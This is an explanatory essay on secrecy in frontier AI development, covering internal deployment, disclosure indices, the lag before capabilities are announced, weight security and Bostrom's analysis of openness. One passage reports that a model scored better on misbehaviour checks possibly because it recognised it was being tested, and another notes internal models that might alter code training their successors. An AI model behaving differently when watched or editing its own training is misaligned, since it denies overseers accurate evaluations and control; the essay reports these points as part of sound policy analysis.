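# Secrecy in Frontier AI Development, and Whether AI Is Safer in Private Hands

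## Who builds AI and who can see it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. They train these systems in private, use them on their own projects, and decide when, and whether, anyone else may use them. Many people who follow the field conclude that the important progress in AI and robotics happens out of public view. When AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) appeared, the leading example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. The evidence has since grown stronger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these,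 a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Some people think that secrecy makes AI safer, since a model that stays inside one company is harder for criminals and hostile states to get. According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release the newest models, and staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Others think that secrecy makes AI more dangerous, because nobody outside can check what the model does or what the company does with it. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the two companies can check what they said.

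A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though some laws define the term by the amount of computation used in training. Training means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does its task well. GPT-2, an early language model, had 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI set by having the model predict the next word across 8 million web pages, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send in requests, or it can make the model open-weight by letting anyone download them. It can shut down its own service at any time, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

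### Ownership and visibility

The question of whether AI is safer in private hands is partly about who owns the work and partly about who can see it. The word "public" blurs the two, because a public laboratory belongs to a state, while a public model is one that anybody can use. Anthropic became a public company in a third sense in November 2026, when it sold shares on a stock exchange, but the sale did not give the public access to its unreleased models. Ownership and visibility can vary independently, as the table shows.

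| | Hidden from the public | Visible to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Owned by a company** | The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | GPT-2, whose weights anyone has been able to download since November 2019 |
| **Owned by a state or group of states** | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which publishes its results |

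A government that took over a secret company laboratory and kept it secret would change who owns the laboratory without making its work any more visible. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the possibility that companies will merge with state projects, and notes that many of its concerns about hidden models would still apply. A company that publishes its model weights gives up secrecy but stays private. The objection to the profit motive is therefore about ownership, and is separate from the objection that nobody can check the work, which is about visibility. Either objection can be sound without the other, and they call for different remedies.

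Real cases do not always fit in one cell. In spring 2026, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The White House had no specific legal power to block the model, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. The technology analyst Evans (2026) reported that by the end of June the US government was letting Anthropic supply its latest models to a named list of about 100 American companies and agencies, and that OpenAI faced the same restrictions. In this case, a private company owned the models, the state had a say in who could use them, and the general public had no access.

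A developer can also be open about some things and secretive about others. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separated technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts. This distinction also matters in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness. Krakovna thought both complete secrecy and complete openness were bad, and proposed deciding item by item. For example, a developer might publish the code that defines a system's goal but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving that goal. It also matters whether a company tells the public, a regulator, or an outside expert bound to confidentiality.

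### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model usually goes through training, internal testing, internal deployment and sometimes a period of limited access before its general release. What outsiders can see of the model changes during this process.

A model first learns to predict text in a long training run, then goes through further rounds that reward good answers. Outsiders normally learn little about a run while it is going on. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count early news of a training run among the facts that would be valuable to a competitor.

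During internal testing, staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. OpenAI spent six months on this kind of work before releasing GPT-4. At this stage, a developer may also give a government institute or a private evaluator access that the public doesn't have. If the public gets an account at all, it comes afterwards, usually in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems.

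Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Stix and colleagues confine the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues also count models that customers can buy, provided that they do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. The wider definition is better for questions of safety, because much of the danger comes from what a model can reach inside the company, and releasing the model does not remove that access. Stix and colleagues note that an internal model may lack the safeguards of the commercial version. For example, developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might also have permission to change the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues could not establish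 how often companies allow this, and they call their account speculative for that reason.

Outsiders see least at this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a release gives regulators something to observe but internal use gives them nothing comparable, so governments lack basic knowledge of which systems are running. The stage can last more than a year, as it did for OpenAI's speech model Voice Engine, according to Stix and colleagues. It can also begin before a model is finished, and Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos widely in the later part of its development.

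Under limited access, a company chooses which outsiders can use its model. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) described the purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare. About 50 partners had access at first, and by June they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. That month, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations. The partners could observe how the model behaved on their own software, while everyone else had only a system card to read.

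Once a model is on general release, anyone can test its behaviour, but its training data and methods generally stay hidden. The company may also have a better model that it has not released. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their large models private and sell cheaper "distilled" models trained to imitate them. If the company also releases a model's weights, researchers can study its internals and modify it, but the weights do not include a record of the training data.

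### From open publication to secrecy

None of this was the norm ten years ago. Corporate laboratories often published their AI research, though Fortune (2015) noted that commercial interests ultimately guided the work. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, and its founding announcement promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders thought human-level AI might do great good or great damage. By the time it arrived, they wanted there to be a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Not needing to make money was supposed to make that possible.

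In private, the founders were less committed to openness than this suggests. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had an interest in what it chose to show. The body of its post ends Sutskever's quotation at "science". VentureBeat printed the rest of the sentence, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

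OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. The first real case was GPT-2, which OpenAI described in a paper in February 2019. It released a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full weights, the data and the training code. OpenAI said it was worried that people would misuse the model for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to allow time for a discussion of what people in the field should publish.

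OpenAI then released the model in stages, putting out progressively larger versions over nine months and giving the largest ones early to selected partners, who studied the dangers. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Because the difference was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full version. It did so in November 2019, after others had already released larger models, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

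People still dispute whether the caution was justified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected at the time that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. It thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Six years later Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in its account of the episode. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage feared the company was moving towards releasing models unless someone could prove an immediate danger. The absence of known misuse does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and the delay may have helped prevent misuse. In OpenAI's favor, it gave its reasons publicly, invited outsiders to test them, and eventually released the model.

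OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that the model scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, but omitted its size, the hardware and amount of computation used to train it, and how OpenAI had assembled the data and trained the model. For GPT-2, the company had at least given the size and explained how it collected its web pages. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for the omissions. OpenAI said it would share further technical details with some third parties, but set no date for telling anyone else.

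Sutskever told the journalist Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition, but would become more important as models grew more powerful. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI replied that people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing its training data. Sutskever agreed that wider study of the models would teach people more about them, and said this was why OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

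In 2026 developers publish a good deal about the models they release, including test scores, but much less about the ones they use themselves. Some still publish model weights. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Their gap to models that nobody outside the companies can test is presumably wider. *AI Researchers' Views* reports clear answers from 20 people on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half thought companies would keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but the result agrees with what Mills heard from inside the companies.

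### Three motives for secrecy

Over these years, companies have mainly justified their secrecy by citing commercial advantage and security. Critics suspect that they also want to avoid scrutiny.

The most obvious motive for secrecy is commercial. Sutskever told Vincent that GPT-4 was hard to build and that many companies wanted to build the same thing. Automated AI research, the use of models to help build the next models, strengthens this motive. A company that sells access to a model that can speed up research gives its rivals a means to catch up. Stix and colleagues argue that the profit from selling access may come to seem small compared with the gain from using the model internally.

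Security as a reason for secrecy covers two fears. One is that people will use a released model to do harm, which was OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 and Anthropic's about Mythos. The other is that someone will steal the weights and get the model, including any capabilities the public versions lack. Both fears can justify keeping the weights locked up, but they are much weaker reasons for not disclosing that a model exists or what a company uses it for.

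Avoiding scrutiny is a harder motive to show, because no company gives it as a reason for secrecy. Vincent reported a suspicion that OpenAI hid GPT-4's training data to avoid copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. His silence is consistent with a commercial motive as well as a legal one, and an outsider cannot tell which it was. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar pressure in internal deployment, where a company that admits its models work with little human supervision may attract public or regulatory attention.

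One way to separate the motives for secrecy is to ask whom a company could safely tell. A company that fears competitors can inform a regulator who keeps the information confidential, and one that fears misuse or theft can inform trusted experts through a secure channel. Charnock and colleagues recommend such arrangements, with summaries for the public and details for regulators and third parties under confidentiality agreements. A company that fears scrutiny, however, does not want to tell the regulator, and Charnock and colleagues concede that no redaction removes the risk that regulators will dislike what they find. They reply that companies benefit from discovering problems early. This is persuasive when the problem is a faulty safeguard, but much less so when fixing it would mean losing the company's lead.

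## What AI and robotics companies keep hidden

Anyone can count what a company leaves out of its disclosures, though its motive for secrecy is hard to establish from outside. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) counted these omissions for 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. A foundation model is any large model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the term is wider than "frontier model".

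### Scoring what companies disclose

The Index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. To satisfy one indicator, a company must disclose how much computation the final training run used. For another, it must disclose its five largest sources of licensed data. The researchers ask each company to report on its own practices, score what they receive, and let the company clarify its answers. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the public information themselves.

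The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in December 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that middle-ranked companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

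The two averages can't be compared directly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so an answer that earned a point in 2024 might not earn one in 2025. They also scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, got 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

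Some of the rest is a real loss of information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computation and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This omission is better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score is, because it does not depend on how the researchers worded their questions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, though the list of companies had changed.

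The Index also weights every indicator equally, so a company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for naming the outsiders who tested its model for dangers. Because the Index scores each company's flagship model, a developer could in principle score 100 while using a much stronger model that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Training data and methods

The staff who collect and filter a model's training data know what is in it. A publisher or data-labelling firm knows only the part it supplied, and the public usually knows very little. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. This omission makes the published scores harder to trust, because a model that has already seen the questions can do well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Publishing a model's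 weights does not make up for the missing disclosure. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let people download their models, and both scored below the study's average for transparency.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal part of what AI companies keep hidden about their data, but courts examine only the data that someone has sued over. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, court proceedings showed that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

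In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Newer data cut the computation needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, while newer model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. If the same holds inside the big companies, data is both what they disclose least and what has helped them most. It is far from certain that it does, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than the biggest commercial runs, and they could test only published recipes and data.

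Universities cannot close this gap by building their own frontier models. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023, although academic institutions still produced the most highly cited research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Academics who want to study a frontier model therefore usually have to study one that belongs to someone else, on terms the owner sets.

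Basic facts about a model's design are often missing too. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points in the part of the Index that covers a model's size, architecture and similar properties. Methods are even more sensitive. When Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be much more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. In a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more detail, but everyone else had to guess, and one guess was that Anthropic had enlarged or improved the first stage of training. The cause of the gains matters because, if models were already speeding up their own development,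 that would be a reason to expect faster progress and greater danger.

### How outsiders get computation wrong

Companies seldom say how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. They usually multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the chips' capacity that did useful work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so 25,000 of them could perform about 6.4 × 10^25 in 95 days. If a third of this capacity did useful work, the run took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

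Each of these inputs can be wrong, and for most models there is no leak. An estimator might then start from the number of chips a company owns, but has to guess how many it used for training rather than for serving customers or running experiments. An estimator can also work backwards from how good the model is, but this overestimates the computation if the developer has found ways to get the same quality with less.

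In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published previously undisclosed company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

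*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that reward good answers. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic had left out a compute-heavy part of training. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" still allows for the largest models having used more, and Anthropic did not give a number for each model. The error matters in practice because several laws use 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. backslashN also worried about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might need less computing power than the agreements' designers assumed.

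OpenAI had opened a different set of figures two weeks before. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

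where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 of about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Companies normally treat these numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

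The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss on OpenAI's curve had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress must therefore have come from the later stages of training, which outsiders could not have established from the products alone. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI made it on its own internal code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubted but could not rule out.

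Even an accurate loss figure can mislead about a model's ability. Anthropic rates models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. The extra ability came from reinforcement learning, which hardly affects the loss. Kaplan concluded that loss sets a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit.

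### The lag between a capability and the news of it

Companies usually guard an unreleased model's capabilities more closely than any other fact about it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected human-level AI to stay secret for some months as well, with only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff aware of what the newest systems could do.

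Kokotajlo offered the range as a guess, but it can now be compared with some cases with known dates. It helps to separate when the public heard of a capability from when they could use it.

| | Existed inside the company | Public learned of it | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | Late March 2026, through a leak | June 2026, in the comparable Fable 5 |
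| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 15–16 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | The proof, at once; the model, unclear |
| Anthropic's September internal model | September 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's November internal model | November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 |

The Mythos dates come from two commentators. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how long the company held the model back, and thezvi's *AI #162* describes the leak. Without the leak, the public would not have learned about the model until Anthropic announced it in April.

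Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, worked with Claude for about six weeks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge announced the result on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The result was therefore secret for less than a week, but the delay was not for mathematical reasons. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) recounts that Alpöge first messaged Amodei to ask about announcing it. Alpöge wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", called the timing horrible, and denied any cynical motive.

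Five days is far shorter than three months, but it measures the delay in announcing the theorem, not the model that proved it. Mills's sources described that model as an unreleased research version of Claude, while the announcement did not state which version Alpöge had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. The public's one early sign came in August, when Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude model had made partial progress on the same problem. Outsiders could not tell from this whether a full proof was weeks or decades away.

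Kaplan's charts allow a better estimate, because they put released and unreleased models on one scale. They include three models that Anthropic had used only internally, dated August, September and November 2026. A Chinese article about the charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their scores as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. So since September the company had been using a stronger model than any its customers could buy in December, and the public found this out about three months later. The November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 was larger than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic did the scoring itself, and outsiders cannot repeat it on the unreleased models.

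Rival companies also lack inside information. Anthropic's charts included OpenAI's released models, but Anthropic had no capability score for the unreleased model OpenAI was using in November, only the loss that Pachocki had published.

Several of the cases have lags shorter than three months, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. This does not show that the guess was too high, because a lag can be measured only after somebody reveals the capability. The known cases leave out everything that is still secret, which is likely to include the longest delays. The two companies also published their curves to support a public argument about slowing AI development, and might not do so again. The lag could grow if companies or governments postpone releases while development continues. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this objection to holding models back for safety testing.

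### Internal use, safety tests and incidents

Outsiders can judge how good a model is more easily than they can infer how a company uses it internally. Public tests can measure a released model's programming skill, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That evidence has to come from the companies. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Pachocki wrote that AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement how much faster the work goes, since code is only part of research and some code matters much more than the rest.

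In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to report regularly how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. It admitted there that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Until the evaluators start work, these measurements too depend on the company's own reporting.

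A dispute about a training delay shows how little outsiders can verify. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objected that outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see the new one. The blog did find independent support in Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, where the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the blog's author believed that Anthropic had really moved something. Financial filings are useful for this reason, but companies write them for investors and cover internal AI use only where it affects the business.

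The big developers publish more about safety results than about any other layer. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose which dangers they tested for and what they found, but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. Even people who have the results can find them hard to interpret. In Anthropic's automated checks for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, as 机器之心 reports, and may have behaved better because of that. Kaplan drew a less comforting conclusion than the misbehaviour scores alone would suggest.

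A company may also know about incidents that leave no trace in any product. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how its researchers design models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. The *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. Outsiders found other incidents. AI Frontiers lists two from 2025: security researchers discovered an opening into DeepSeek's databases, and a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Both exposures were visible from the internet. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a model misbehaves on a company's own network and the staff catch it. The number of publicly known incidents is therefore a minimum, and a company with few of them may be careful or may not have disclosed others.

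### Robots and driverless cars

A robot's behaviour is visible in a way that a language model's is not, but the maker usually chooses when and where people see it. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported in 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had testified to details the video left out: the car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in advance, drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

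Videos of humanoid robots can leave out who is controlling the robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a clip of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then acknowledged that it could not yet do so autonomously. A person was guiding its movements from nearby. Even a clip of a robot acting alone does not show how many attempts failed, whether the objects were in familiar positions, or how long the robot can work before it needs help. To judge how reliable a robot is, an outsider needs its success rate over a stated number of trials in a place the developer did not prepare.

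Independent tests exist for robot models that outsiders can run. Physical Intelligence, a Californian company, published the weights of its π0 model in 2025. *RoboArena* (Atreya et al., 2025) describes a network of seven academic institutions that tested seven general-purpose robot models, including versions of π0, on the same type of robot arm. In more than 600 comparisons, evaluators ran two models on a task of their own choosing without knowing which was which. Outsiders cannot test a model this way if its maker keeps both the model and the robot to itself.

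Safety testing of humanoid robots is even less visible. In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure, an American humanoid maker, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The public has no test results to help it judge between them.

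Driverless cars are much better documented, mainly because they use public roads. California has for years required companies testing them to report collisions and how often a test driver had to take over. Since 2021 the federal road-safety regulator has required reports of certain crashes nationwide. These records let outsiders check some of what companies claim. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury. Waymo has an interest in that result, but it published the underlying data, and other researchers can look for the same crashes in the regulator's files.

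The records also have gaps. Tesla has asked the regulator to withhold its written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, so readers can see when and where a collision happened but not what the car did. Takeover counts depend on each company's judgement of when a driver needed to step in. Crash reports also do not show how often remote staff helped cars on trips that ended safely, so a low crash rate is good evidence that the whole service, including those staff, is safe, but weaker evidence that the software alone is.

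## The case that secrecy makes AI safer

Companies disclose least about the unreleased models that could do the most harm, and there are good reasons to think this secrecy protects people. An attacker cannot use a model that nobody outside the company has. A developer whose rivals cannot copy its work stays ahead of them, and can use some of that time to make its models safer. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, keeping the flaw secret gives people time to fix it before attackers learn of it.

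Each argument justifies hiding something different. Fear of attackers is a reason to protect weights and detailed methods. The wish to stay ahead is a reason to hide any technical knowledge that would help a rival. The need to repair weaknesses is a reason to hide only those weaknesses, and only until somebody has fixed them.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from attackers

Withholding research prevents an attack only if some attacker wants the research, can use it, and cannot get it any other way. Even then, publishing it might have helped defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned these conditions into a framework for deciding what to publish. They left out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their conclusions apply only to security.

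Publishing a discovery most helps attackers who can understand it but could not have made it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and publication makes little difference to attackers above or below it. Who falls into the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had not quite reached it. Code helps weaker teams that could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training run.

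Disclosure helps defenders if they learn something new, a remedy exists, and they can spread it cheaply. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates then deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, building by building. Disclosure in nuclear engineering helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but does not help anyone protect against one.

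Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often be more like exploiting a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. The researchers who built Grover, a generator of fake news articles meant for studying the threat, found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Catching faked voices might also require monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not count attacks, so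 the size of that fraction is unknown.

The usual objection to secrecy is that others will rediscover whatever one company withholds. Two master's students at Brown University made this point in 2019 by reproducing GPT-2 and publishing their version while OpenAI was still holding back its own. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that a state may employ researchers who can repeat the work, but most criminals do not, so a decision about publishing should consider all possible attackers, not just the most capable. They also thought researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice if the field can agree on a policy, but a company acting alone gains only the time until the next one publishes, which may not be long when open-weight models are only months behind.

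Secrecy is also weakest against the attackers with the most resources. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can resist ordinary criminals but not a capable state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

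ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards its developer adds for customers. No public evidence shows that this has happened to either company. But TIME's *Exclusive Report* says that in 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. A foreign intelligence service could therefore obtain a model that university researchers are not allowed to study, much as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb before the American public did.

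Better security would narrow this gap but slow research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. A company that keeps its models unpublished without taking these measures protects them from the public and most criminals, but not from the states most able to misuse them.

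### What Bostrom would share and withhold

The best-known analysis of openness is Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, written in 2017, when the leading companies still published most of their research. It focuses mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such systems raise a control problem, which is how to make them do what their designers intend, and a political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls them serves the common good. Bostrom's view of openness depended on what a developer was open about.

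| Kind of openness | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, risky when very advanced AI is close | Spreads useful technology, but later helps rivals catch up with a leader that may need to slow down |
| Data | No separate verdict | Once rivals share algorithms, data and computing power are the main things that still separate them |
| Safety techniques and knowledge of risks | Good, unless it gives away too much else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
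| Capabilities and forecasts | Double-edged | Society and governments can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust, and favours projects whose goals many people share |

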